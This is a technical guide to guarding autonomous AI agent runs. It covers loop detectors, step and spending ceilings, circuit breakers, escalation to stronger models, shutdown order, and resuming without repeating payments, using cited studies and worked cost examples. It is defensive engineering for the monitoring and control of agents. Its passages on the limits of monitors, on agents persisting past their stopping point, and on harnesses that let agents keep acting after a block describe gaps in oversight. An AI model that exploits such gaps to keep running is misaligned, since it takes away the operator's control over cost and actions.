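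Setting the error rate for the whole run is safer. Wang and colleagues choose the threshold and the number of alarms together, so that the monitor stops about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor makes no decisions in the first 20 steps. It saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens, depending on the agent's model. On Qwen3.6-27B, it saved 20.4%, while a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. Ruan and colleagues, whose classifiers use a model's internal activations, also set one target for the whole run but divide the permitted errors unevenly among the checks. At a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, this saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check.

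### Halting at the first repeat

The DeLoop data from Chen and colleagues show the effect of a very strict trip condition. The loop and failure rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro give these counts for its 300 runs with summaries:

| | Failed | Succeeded | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an exact repeat | 49 | 54 | 103 |
| Without | 23 | 174 | 197 |
| All runs | 72 | 228 | 300 |

Halting at the first repeat would have caught 49 of the 72 failures (68%), but it would also have cut the success rate from 76% to 58%. Runs that contained a repeat still succeeded 52% of the time, so halting would be worthwhile only if finishing the run cost more than about half of what a success was worth.

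A higher threshold should do better. A healthy agent may repeat a call once by accident, while a stuck agent will soon repeat it again. Around step 100 of the earlier worked example, a step costs about 4 cents, so waiting for four more consecutive repeats costs only about 16 cents. With the higher threshold, the guard won't stop successful runs that have only a few repeats.

How much a higher threshold helps depends on how many repeats successful and failed runs contain. Nobody seems to have published a curve of false halts and caught failures for each number of repeats. *Divergent Paths* (2026) has a similar curve for a trained predictor, which stops a run when it is confident of either success or failure. At a threshold of 90% confidence, the predictor stopped 45% of runs on Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and saved 20% of the steps. Its predictions were right for 84% of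 the runs it stopped, so about 7% of all runs were stopped on a wrong prediction.

### Stop agents that have finished

Some agents waste money after they have solved the task. Yang and colleagues replayed about 6,000 recorded runs on real software bugs and used hidden tests to check the agent's code changes (its patch) at intermediate points. In a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B's own tests passed in 60% of runs. It then issued 18 more commands on average, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had.

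The study's best simple rule ends a run when the agent's tests have passed twice on the same patch. In 386 new runs, it saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point, though the true loss could be more than 2 points. Stopping at the first pass saved more money but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 points. Passing tests don't prove that a patch is good, since the hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the agent's own tests had passed.

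The loss depends on what the agent would have done next. Yang and colleagues write the lost success as

r · u · δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its patch, and δ the average net gain in success from such a change. In SWE-agent, a more elaborate harness, the same model changed its patch after the stopping point in 40% of the stopped runs, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. The changes were about equally useful (δ was 0.08 and 0.07), so the rule cost 2.8 points in SWE-agent and only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent over all the runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping improved the results.

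An operator can read r and u from ordinary logs without knowing which runs succeeded. Only δ requires a reliable test of the result.

### Set ceilings from past runs

The lengths of successful runs are a good basis for a ceiling. The lengths of all runs are less suitable because, as Wang and colleagues note, failed runs tend to be longer. Suppose an operator has records of n successful runs of one type of task and sets the ceiling at the longest. If the next successful run comes from the same population, the chance that it exceeds the ceiling is at most

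1 / (n + 1).

With 19 past runs this is 5%, and with 99 it is 1%. With fewer records, the operator should add a larger margin.

Each type of task needs its own limit. Suppose an agent answers short questions in 95% of its successful runs and repairs software in the other 5%, which are all longer. A limit at the 99th percentile of all run lengths stops only 1% of the runs, but these are all repairs, so it stops one repair in five.

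Gao and Peng proposed a much tighter ceiling, stopping agents at the 75th percentile of their earlier run lengths. When Yang and colleagues applied this to their recorded runs, it saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. Submitting the current patch at the ceiling, instead of discarding it, reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points. *EET* (2026) describes a version that starts at the 25th percentile and allows one extension, to the 50th, which half of the earlier runs exceeded.

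A generous step ceiling often costs less than a tight one. In the worked example, raising the ceiling from 200 to 400 steps increases the most a run can cost from $7.78 to $23.52. If one run in 100 runs away, the higher ceiling adds about 16 cents per run on average. If one run in 100 would succeed under the higher ceiling but not the lower one, and a success is worth $50, the lower ceiling loses 50 cents per run on average. Twice the length of the longest successful run is a reasonable starting ceiling, provided a spending cap covers all agents together.

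Old records can make a ceiling too low because they don't include successes that an earlier ceiling prevented. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents' costs, uses a set of runs that excludes every run that reached its iteration limit, so the longest runs are missing. The error grows if a team keeps updating its ceiling from such data. If the team resets the ceiling every quarter to the 95th percentile of recorded successful runs, and the tasks stay the same, each update cuts off another 5% of the remaining successes. After a year, the ceiling stops 19% of the runs that would originally have succeeded. The team can avoid this by giving a random sample of runs a much higher ceiling.

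Ceilings also become outdated when the harness or the model changes. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 51 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 93 in SWE-agent, so a limit that suits the first harness could stop many healthy runs in the second. A more capable model may finish old tasks faster, but people will give it longer ones. The operator should recalculate the ceiling after each such change and check which limits its agents reach. *CodeClash* (2025), a programming competition for models, gave agents 30 turns and $1 per round. They almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often used up their turns.

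### Compare rules by the successes they lose

*StopLoss* (2026), a method for stopping agents that will probably fail, measures its benefit by cost per retained solve, which is the total cost, including the monitor's, divided by the number of tasks the agent still solves. This is better than counting saved tokens, but it can make a bad stopping rule look good. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 76 succeed, so each success costs $2.63. A stopping rule cuts the total cost by 30%, but only 58 runs succeed. The cost per success falls to $2.41, but the operator has given up 18 successes to save $60, which is a bad trade if a success is worth more than $3.33.

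Dividing the share of cost a rule saves by the share of tasks it loses gives a break-even value, which allows a rough comparison between rules. A value of 10 means the rule is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than ten times the cost of an average run.

| Rule | Agent | Saved | Success lost | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling at the 75th percentile | Qwen3.6-27B | 13–21% of cost | 8–16 points | about 1 to 3 |
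| Number of steps, with 5% false halts | Qwen3.6-27B | 11.4% of tokens | about 3.3 points | 3.4 |
| End the run when stuck | Qwen3-8B | 12.8% of steps | 3.4 points | 3.8 |
| Trained monitor, with 5% false halts | Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% of tokens | about 3.3 points | 6.1 |
| Tests passed twice, SWE-agent | Qwen3.6-27B | 54.2% of cost | 2.8 points | 19 |
| Tests passed twice, mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.6-27B | 22.8% of cost | 1.0 point | 23 |

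The rows come from different experiments and measure cost in different ways, so only the large differences matter. If an average run costs $1 and a bug fix is worth $50, none of these rules is worthwhile. For valuable tasks, a guard should halt a run only when success has become very unlikely or the cost is far outside the range of past runs. Stricter rules suit cheap tasks, or tasks the operator can easily repeat.

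### Larger budgets can bring more success

A long run may be using its budget well. McFadyen and colleagues raised the token budgets on several benchmarks well above the usual limits. The table shows the average gain in success rate for six models, compared with the upper end of the budgets other evaluations use. The last column divides the additional tokens by that gain, assuming every run used the whole increase, so the actual figures are lower.

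| Benchmark | Budget per run | Gain in success | Additional tokens per additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | at most 42 million |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | at most 77 million |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | at most 210 million |
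| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | at most 5.2 billion |

At Fable 5.2's cache-read price, the token total in the FrontierMath row would cost about $15, and the total in the SWE-Bench Pro row about $1,000. A larger budget can therefore be well worth the money for mathematics but not for software repair. But the SWE-Bench Pro agents already had generous budgets, whereas some evaluations allow only 50 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues convert to about 473,000 tokens. The gains also varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

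Better models may benefit more from a high ceiling. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and in a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. These models date from April 2025 to April 2026, so a ceiling based on their results could be too low for current models.

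Extra time can also make a result worse. The gains reflect the best answer an agent submitted. For agents that received no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers scored the first or last answer instead of the best. The fall was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. A harness that allows long runs should keep earlier results.

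### A legitimate run with 10,000 agents

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 317 million steps at ten seconds per step.

Any ordinary ceiling would have stopped this work. If each agent had cost $14 an hour, as in the cached 200-step example, a $500 budget would have lasted a few seconds and the whole run would have cost about $12 million. The actual cost may have been very different. The example also shows why V in the stopping rule is a matter of judgement, since the prize for the problem is $1 million but the result was presumably worth much more to OpenAI.

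For a task like this, someone has to approve a special budget in advance. The guards also need to stop only the part of the run that triggered them. Suppose a detector checks each agent once an hour and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. Over 880,000 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 59%. The project loses almost nothing if an alarm stops one agent, but if it stops all of them, the guard will probably cause the project to fail.

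### False halts in Cursor

The code editor Cursor has stopped several kinds of legitimate work. In the forum thread *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user asked for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer has 98 zeros in a row. Cursor stopped the response with the message "Agent Looping Detected", and did the same with other models. A staff member agreed it looked like a false alarm and suggested putting the digits in a code block, which worked.

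Browser work has caused similar trouble. *Too aggressive loop detection* describes an agent that was testing a button beyond the edge of the page. Cursor stopped the agent while it was trying to get around the problem, then stopped it again soon after the user resumed the run, this time without an option to resume. Another user was developing a server that offers tools to agents, and testing it required many calls in quick succession. Cursor interrupted every test, even when the calls used different tools, so the user finished the work in another program. Cursor's staff called the problem a known issue, especially when agents use the browser.

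A false halt can also destroy finished work. In *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes*, the user could only retry after a halt, which undid every change since their last message. The tokens used for the lost work still counted towards the user's limit. The halts came after three or four minutes at first, but later within 10 to 30 seconds, and the user stopped using Gemini models in Cursor.

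A third user in the browser thread, however, saw the detector as a way to save tokens, and used each halt to give the agent more precise instructions. This can work well when someone is at the screen, but it doesn't help when an agent runs overnight. These threads show how false halts happen, but not how common they are.

### Fixed ceilings or trust in the model

Microloop, a small loop detector, blocks the third identical call and places no limit on calls that differ. Its developers argue against counting steps because a limit of ten would stop a valid 15-step task, yet allow an agent that starts looping at step 2 to waste eight more calls.

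This is a good argument against low ceilings, but an agent that keeps rewording the same search could continue forever. The developers also report 0% false positives in their tests but don't describe them. The quick-start example compares only the calls, so it could block an agent that reruns the same tests after each edit.

Developers of the coding agent Koda went further in trusting the model and deleted the limit on how many steps a child agent may take. In koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, they justify this with the principle "Build for the world six months from now" and note that the coding tools Codex and Zed have no such limit either. Child agents still stop if the user cancels them, the provider ends the response, the context runs out or the loop detector trips. The main agent keeps a limit of 200 steps, which the user can extend by 50 or 200.

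Koda's detector sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and stops the run the second time this happens. Sending a reminder first prevents many false halts. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of healthy runs get at least one, but only 26% get at least two. The alarm count never resets, so two unrelated alarms hundreds of steps apart can still end a long run. The detector also compares only the first 200 characters of the arguments, so five successive rewrites of a long file can look identical if the file name and opening lines stay the same.

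The evidence on whether models stop at the right time is mixed. In *AgentGA* (2026), agents worked on 16 programming competitions with a fixed allowance of experiments. Fourteen of the 16 stopped before using 90% of it, after a median of 12.5%. Eleven of those 14 had found their best result in the last fifth of their experiments, so some may have stopped too early. Yang and colleagues found that a model often continued when it could have stopped. When they asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether to submit, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and in most of the others the patch was already correct.

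Better models may well make step limits for child agents unnecessary. But Koda's remaining limits don't restrict the total cost if many child agents each keep making new calls, and context compression can remove the limit that a full context would impose. A shared spending cap limits the total cost without restricting how many steps any one agent takes. The strongest objections to ceilings are to low step limits, and they don't apply to a spending cap set at several times the cost of the most expensive successful run.

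### Test the guard before it may halt anything

In observe-only mode, a guard records when it would have halted a run but lets the run continue. The operator can also test a guard on records of old runs, because a rule that only ends runs doesn't change anything before the halt. According to Yang and colleagues, such a test is exact when the records contain everything that the guard and the evaluation use, and the guard doesn't affect the agent or its surroundings before it acts. A rule that sends reminders, blocks calls or changes the prompt alters what happens next, so testing it requires new runs.

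Recorded runs also make the comparison much more precise, because both versions share the same random outcomes up to the halt. Yang and colleagues needed 56 tasks to detect a change of 2 percentage points in the success rate with recorded runs, and 1,184 with separate new runs.

The operator replays each run through the candidate rules and notes the first step at which each rule would have tripped. Together with the final result, this gives the missing curve for the operator's own agent. The following invented figures are for 1,000 runs, of which 800 succeeded:

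| Exact repeats before a halt | Failures caught | False halts | Cost saved | Net result, success worth $20 | Net result, success worth $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 190 | $890 | −$2,910 | −$37,110 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | $624 | −$176 | −$7,376 |
| 5 | 105 | 8 | $510 | +$350 | −$1,090 |
| 10 | 80 | 2 | $361 | +$321 | −$39 |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | $200 | +$200 | +$200 |

The best threshold is 5 for the less valuable tasks and 20 for the more valuable ones, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. An operator who tries many rules should choose one using half of the runs and check it on the other half, because the best of many rules may have done well by chance.

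A guard that causes no false halts in testing may still cause some in use. If it stops none of 300 successful runs, its false-halt rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If only 20 of those runs were long, the rate for long runs could be as high as 14%. The operator should report long runs separately and collect more of them before relying on the guard for long tasks.

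After the replay, the guard should observe live runs for a while without halting them, since new tasks may differ from old ones. The spending cap stays active to limit the damage a runaway agent can do. Once the guard can halt runs, it is still useful to let a small random share of flagged runs continue up to the cap, because otherwise the operator can't tell how many of the halted runs would have succeeded.

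## Decide what happens when a guard trips

When a guard trips, the harness can respond without ending the run. It can start with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, and use more disruptive ones only if the agent carries on in the same way.

### Order the responses by the cost of a false alarm

The table estimates these costs for an agent with a 100,000-token prompt at Fable 5.2's prices. It assumes that a person's time costs $60 an hour and that the agent is working on a bug fix worth $50.

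| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Weakness if the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Record the alarm | almost nothing | the loop continues |
| Tell the agent | under a cent, plus a possible distraction | the agent may ignore the message |
| Refuse the one call | about $0.04 for a wasted step | the agent can try again |
| Give a stronger model one turn | about $0.80 to read the history without a cache | the stronger model may fail too |
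| Pause for a person | $5 for five minutes' work, $1 to cache the prompt again, and the wait | nobody may be available |
| End the run | up to $50 | rented machines may keep running |

The order can change with the task. Refusing a status check, for example, can ruin a run that depends on it.

The harness should skip the mild responses when waiting is expensive. If it had sent the accounting agent a reminder and waited five seconds for a reaction, the agent would have spent about $70 in that time. Payments and deletions also justify an immediate refusal, because the harness may not be able to undo them.

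*RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robot agents, uses a different sequence for each kind of failure. A robot that makes no progress replans part of its task and then switches to another skill. After an unsafe action, it stops and hands over to a person. Each recovery attempt counts toward a limit for that response and an overall limit. The harness also records the evidence before the next attempt, so it can block a failed action from being repeated without new evidence.

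Telling the agent takes little effort, and it often seems to work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta with a reviewer that reads coding sessions at regular intervals and sends the agent corrections. In sessions with one correction, 90.9% of agents recovered, compared with 79.1% in sessions with several. The first figure is inflated because an agent that doesn't recover tends to get another correction, which moves it into the second group. Some agents would also have recovered without help.

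In a 15-day comparison with a control group, the corrections reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and engineer interventions by 4.2%. These averages include sessions that needed no correction. In a sample of agents that failed to recover, 37% had ignored the advice, so the harness needs a stronger response for when a correction fails.

### OpenRouter's graded actions

With the thresholds OpenRouter recommends, the harness records a repeated call when the streak reaches 2, refuses it at 3 and ends the run at 6. If the streak has passed several thresholds, the strongest action applies. Developers can also set the harness to message the agent and to give a stronger model a turn.

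In OpenRouter's example, the harness records at a count of 2, brings in a stronger model at 3, refuses at 5 and ends the run at 8. The stronger model takes one turn, and then the cheaper one continues. The example allows two such turns per conversation, and pausing the run doesn't reset that limit. OpenRouter treats bringing in the stronger model as milder than a refusal, although it usually costs more. That order makes sense for a harmless search, because the stronger model may find a way forward, but the harness should refuse a repeated payment before it brings in the stronger model.

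OpenRouter warns developers that if they refuse calls without setting a point at which the run ends, a model can retry forever unless another limit stops it. Chen and colleagues found that refusals hardly reduced a small model's attempts to repeat itself. At 4 cents per step and six steps per minute, such retries cost about $14 an hour.

The harness can't refuse a repeated sentence or a repeated search on OpenRouter's servers, because by the time it detects the repeat, the model has already written the text or the server has already run the search. With the recommended settings, it can only record these repeats until the count reaches 6, when it ends the run.

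That final threshold may never take effect. According to OpenRouter's *Stop Conditions*, a run ends after five steps if the developer sets no other limit. A streak grows by at most one per step, so a new run with this default can't reach a streak of 6.

OpenClaw has replaced the detector described earlier with a simpler guard that is on by default and no longer compares results. It adds a note to the third identical call in a row and ends the agent's turn at the 20th. The 17 calls after the note would cost about $0.68 at 4 cents each. That much repetition is tolerable when the agent is reading a file, but not when it is buying something.

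In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode pauses and asks the user after blocking 3 actions in a row or 20 in total. In an unattended run with no way to ask, the harness keeps blocking the action but lets Claude continue working, so the run needs a separate limit that ends it.

### Choose a recovery under a budget

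After a failure, it may be better to let the same model try again or to pay for a stronger one. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CodeRescue*, trained a small model, the router, to make this choice for programming problems. When a solution by GPT-5.4-nano failed its tests, the router picked one of three actions:

- **Reflect:** the same model repairs its code with the help of the error output.
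- **Replan:** the same model discards the code and starts from a new plan.
- **Escalate:** the stronger GPT-5.4 solves the problem.

The researchers tried all three actions on each failed problem and trained the router to choose the cheapest one that worked. The router gives each action a score s between 0 and 1 and chooses the action with the highest value of

s − λ·c,

where c is the action's cost and λ controls how much cost matters. Suppose escalating scores 0.55 and costs 7.22 thousandths of a dollar, while replanning scores 0.35 and costs 1.59. The router escalates when λ is 0. It switches to replanning once λ exceeds (0.55 − 0.35) / (7.22 − 1.59), or about 0.036.

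An operator with an average budget of B per failure can test different values of λ on n earlier failures and take the smallest one for which

(n·C + c_max) / (n + 1) ≤ B.

Here C is the average recovery cost at that λ, and c_max is the most a single recovery can cost. Adding c_max allows for the worst case on the next failure. If future failures resemble the earlier ones, the expected cost stays within B. A single recovery can still cost more than B, so the operator also needs a spending cap.

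These are the results for 360 test problems:

| Who or what chooses | Problems solved | Cost per 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|
| always reflect | 27.5% | $1.24 |
| always replan | 45.3% | $1.59 |
| always escalate | 68.6% | $7.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training | 45.3% | $6.67 |
| trained router, limited budget | 71.7% | $2.56 |
| trained router, λ = 0 | 81.7% | $5.51 |

On the limited budget, the router solved more problems than always escalating, at 35% of the cost, because the cheaper model could solve some problems that the stronger one didn't. In a larger set that included the test problems, only the cheaper model could solve 28% of the failures, only the stronger one could solve 45%, and both could solve 27%. The gain from escalating also depends on the pair of models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, always escalating solved 82.1%, while always reflecting solved 76.0%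 at less than a sixth of the cost.

The success rates cover only failures that at least one of the three actions could repair. GPT-5.4-nano failed about half of roughly 27,300 problems. He and colleagues kept 5,376 of these failures for training, calibration and testing, and the three actions couldn't solve most of the rest. Across all failures, the router's 81.7% success rate would be closer to a third. The router also can't give up, which is often the right choice for a runaway agent. It makes only one decision per problem, whereas a long run may need several, and each escalation then requires the stronger model to read a long history.

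### Closed, open and half-open for an agent

The three states of the classic circuit breaker need new definitions for an agent. While the breaker is closed, the agent works normally and the harness tracks repeats, costs and signs of stalled progress. While it is open, the harness refuses the run's model and tool calls. The Agentic Stack's *The Agentic Circuit Breaker* would still let an agent explain what happened or ask for help, which requires keeping a little money in reserve. In the half-open state, the agent gets a few trial steps with a small budget and no access to payments or other irreversible actions.

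A classic breaker waits because a broken service may recover by itself. *HiveMind* (2026), a scheduler for agents that run at the same time, opens its breaker when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, and tries again after ten seconds. A looping agent would pass that trial, because its calls succeed. Waiting doesn't help it either, since the model would receive the same history again. Something has to change before the trial, and success has to mean more than the absence of an error:

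| Reason for opening | What should change first | Successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | missing information, the instructions or the model | several steps with useful new observations and without the old call |
| Repeated tool errors | the tool or its input | one call that works |
| No progress | the plan | a new result that bears on the task |
| Spending limit | a person approves more money | no trial needed |

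One successful step shouldn't lift every restriction. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) gradually returns a repaired tool to full use over several successful calls. A harness can similarly use stricter repeat limits for the next 20 steps.

The number of trials also needs a limit, or the breaker will keep letting a failing agent retry. If the harness allows a three-step trial every ten minutes and the cache expires between trials, each trial costs about $1.10 with a 100,000-token prompt. In an eight-hour night, 48 failed trials would cost about $53.

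tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers* (2026) compares a step limit to a household fuse, because people tend to replace it with a bigger one and never look for the fault. That is a good reason to add a breaker with a trial state. But the operator still needs the step limit and the spending cap in case the breaker fails to recognise a loop.

### Decide which counters survive

A pause, a new message from the user or a restart may reset a counter, depending on the tool:

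| Counter | What resets it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, repeats | different arguments for the same tool | a resume and a new user message |
| OpenClaw, repeats | a different call or new user input | a reminder to the agent |
| Anthropic, blocked actions in a row | any allowed action | further blocked actions |
| Anthropic, all blocked actions | a pause that this counter causes | allowed actions |
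| LangChain, calls per run | a new run | further steps in the same run |
| LangChain, calls per thread | a new thread | a new run in the same thread |

In LangChain, a thread is a conversation that can contain several runs. If you set only the per-run limit in *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* or *toolCallLimitMiddleware*, the agent gets a full new allowance of calls with every user message.

With OpenRouter, a new user message lets a stopped run continue but keeps the streaks, which catches a model that goes straight back to its loop. But if the user writes "I've restarted the server, try again", the same call is now sensible, and it would still count as the seventh repeat and apparently end the run. OpenClaw would allow the call, but would also give a model that is still stuck 19 more attempts. A better rule is to allow one attempt after the user reports a change, and reset the streak only if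 the observation is new.

The spending count should never reset within a task. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, the agent stops after five turns or about 15,000 tokens, but the function that starts the run sets both counters to zero. If another program restarts failed runs, the agent gets a new allowance each time. With the 200-step run from the earlier worked example, a new run could start about every half hour, and fourteen full runs in one night would cost $109 without any of them exceeding its limit. The tutorial's code already saves the tokens of every turn under a session number, so the function could add up the tokens from earlier turns before starting a new run.

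The same mistake can happen with reminders. Suppose the harness reminds the agent after five repeats and ends the run after eight. If it resets the counter after each reminder, the count never reaches eight.

*Agent Loop*, an analysis of Claude Code's source code, describes a safeguard against such errors. The harness sets a flag after it tries an emergency compression of a prompt that is too long. If other code cleared this flag by mistake, the harness could keep compressing a prompt that never fits. To prevent this, every place where the loop continues has to write out all the stored values together, so a programmer can't leave one out by accident.

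### Put the limit in the harness

A model may recognise that it is in a loop and still be unable to leave it. In *Infinite loop bug with AI being self aware*, a Cursor user reports that Claude Code tried and failed to read the same path hundreds of times. Its output described being trapped and included pleas for the user to type something. It had produced more than 800 lines when the user ended the session by hand. A prompt instruction such as "stop if you repeat yourself" would have added no information, because the output already identified the loop.

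Agents can also lose instructions. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose a restriction stated in the conversation when it compresses the history, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee. The harness enforces deny rules, just as it enforces the turn and dollar limits in Anthropic's kit for building agents. Mentioning the limits in the prompt is still useful, because the agent can then do the most important work first.

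### Shut down in the right order

The harness has to stop new activity before it cleans up, because otherwise a parent agent may replace the children it has just lost. It should carry out these steps without the model:

1. Mark the task as stopped in a place that every agent's harness checks, and refuse all new model calls, tool calls and child agents.
2. Stop the child agents that are still running.
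3. Cancel queued jobs, scheduled runs and automatic retries.
4. Copy results from rented machines and shut the machines down.
5. Save the remaining state and a short account of why the run stopped.

For the fourth step, the harness should label each machine with the task's number when renting it, then search the cloud provider's list of machines for that label, because the agent's own notes may be incomplete. If someone had stopped the DN42 agent but left its machines running for another eight hours, they would have cost about $2,200.

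The account of the stop should include the rule that tripped, the last few steps, the money spent and anything still running or uncertain. *Agent Loop* lists ten reasons Claude Code's loop can end, including the turn limit, a model error and an interruption by the user. A specific reason is much more useful than "failed", because only some of these reasons justify a retry.

Some stop settings let an agent keep acting after they trip. When an ordinary stop condition trips, OpenRouter by default executes the tool calls the model has already requested, then gives the model one more turn, without tools, to write an answer. If one of those calls orders a machine, the agent still places the order. OpenRouter's loop detector instead returns an error for each unfinished call.

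A quality check can also prevent the shutdown. In Claude Code, a program called a Stop hook can run when the agent tries to finish and send the agent back to work if something is missing. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes how a faulty hook can keep an agent retrying. The shutdown should bypass such checks, and each check should have its own limit on how often it can send the agent back.

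### Resume without repeating actions

The harness should record each action with lasting effects before it runs, then record the result afterwards. If the run stops in between, the record shows an action with an unknown outcome. The harness can then find out what happened from the bank, the cloud provider or the project's files before the agent continues.

Each payment or order should also carry a unique number, often called an idempotency key, which the harness saves before sending the request. If the seller supports these keys and receives the same number twice, it returns the first result and doesn't charge again. The harness has to reuse the saved number when it resumes, because the seller would treat a new number as a new order.

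Model providers usually require a result for every tool call in the history. According to *Agent Loop*, Claude Code inserts an error for any call without a result. This is fine for a file search but risky for a payment. If the message is "payment failed" but the payment went through, the agent has reason to pay again. A safer message would be "Outcome unknown, check before repeating".

A guard can also stop an agent halfway through changing several files. If the agent works in its own copy of the project, the harness can save the unfinished version and either continue from it or return to the last version that passed the tests.

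### Rehearse a trip

The earlier test with a low step limit shows whether the limit works, but the operator should also rehearse what follows. A good rehearsal includes two child agents, a queued job, one cheap rented machine and a payment in a test account whose reply gets lost. After the trip, the operator checks that

- no agent made another model call
- the machine has disappeared from the provider's list
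- a colleague can tell from the saved account what happened
- the resumed run doesn't pay twice
- the spending counter continues from its old value

The operator should also measure the time from the trip to the last charge, and repeat the rehearsal with the harness crashing halfway through the shutdown. The operator can also estimate how much harm a false alarm does to this agent by interrupting a few healthy runs, resuming them, and recording the extra cost and the share that then fail.

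### One case from warning to resumption

In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a Cursor user reports that after the harness summarised the conversation, the agent kept rereading lines 970 to 1029 of service.go. The following case starts the same way, but its other details are invented. The agent runs on Fable 5.2 and has spent $4.62 on 140 steps when the harness cuts its history to 50,000 tokens.

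| Step | Agent | Harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | reads the lines | executes the call and caches the shorter history | $0.52 |
| 142 | reads them again | records the repeat | $0.03 |
| 143 | reads them again | adds a note that the file hasn't changed | $0.03 |
| 144 | requests them again | refuses the call | $0.03 |
| 145 | requests them again | refuses the call and opens the breaker | $0.03 |
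| 146 | requests them again in a trial | reopens the breaker and alerts a person | $0.03 |
| 147–149 | reads another file, edits it and runs the tests | allows a second trial and closes the breaker | $0.59 |
| 150–179 | finishes the fix | counts as usual | about $1.00 |

Before the trial at step 146, the harness puts the requested lines at the end of the prompt, in case the agent has lost track of them. When that fails, the harness stops a child agent that was testing the program on a $3-an-hour machine, copies the test log and releases the machine. If the person doesn't look until the next morning, eight hours later, releasing the machine saves $24. The saved account also lists a bug tracker comment that may or may not have been posted, because the connection failed while the agent was posting it.

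The person checks after 20 minutes. They see in the full log that at step 96 the agent moved the function it is now looking for to another file. The summary leaves this out. The person adds one sentence to the summary, finds the comment on the bug tracker and marks it as posted. This takes five minutes and costs $5.

The interruption cost about $5.65: $0.15 for the repeated steps, $5 for the person and about $0.50 to cache the prompt again. Starting over would have cost slightly less, $4.62 to get back to step 140, but the new run could have hit the same problem. Without a guard, the loop would have cost at least $10 an hour.

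When the breaker closes, the harness resets the repeat count for those lines. It keeps its totals for spending and steps, and its record of the two trials. If the breaker opens again, the harness will end the run. The person also changes the summary instructions so that future summaries list any code the agent has moved.
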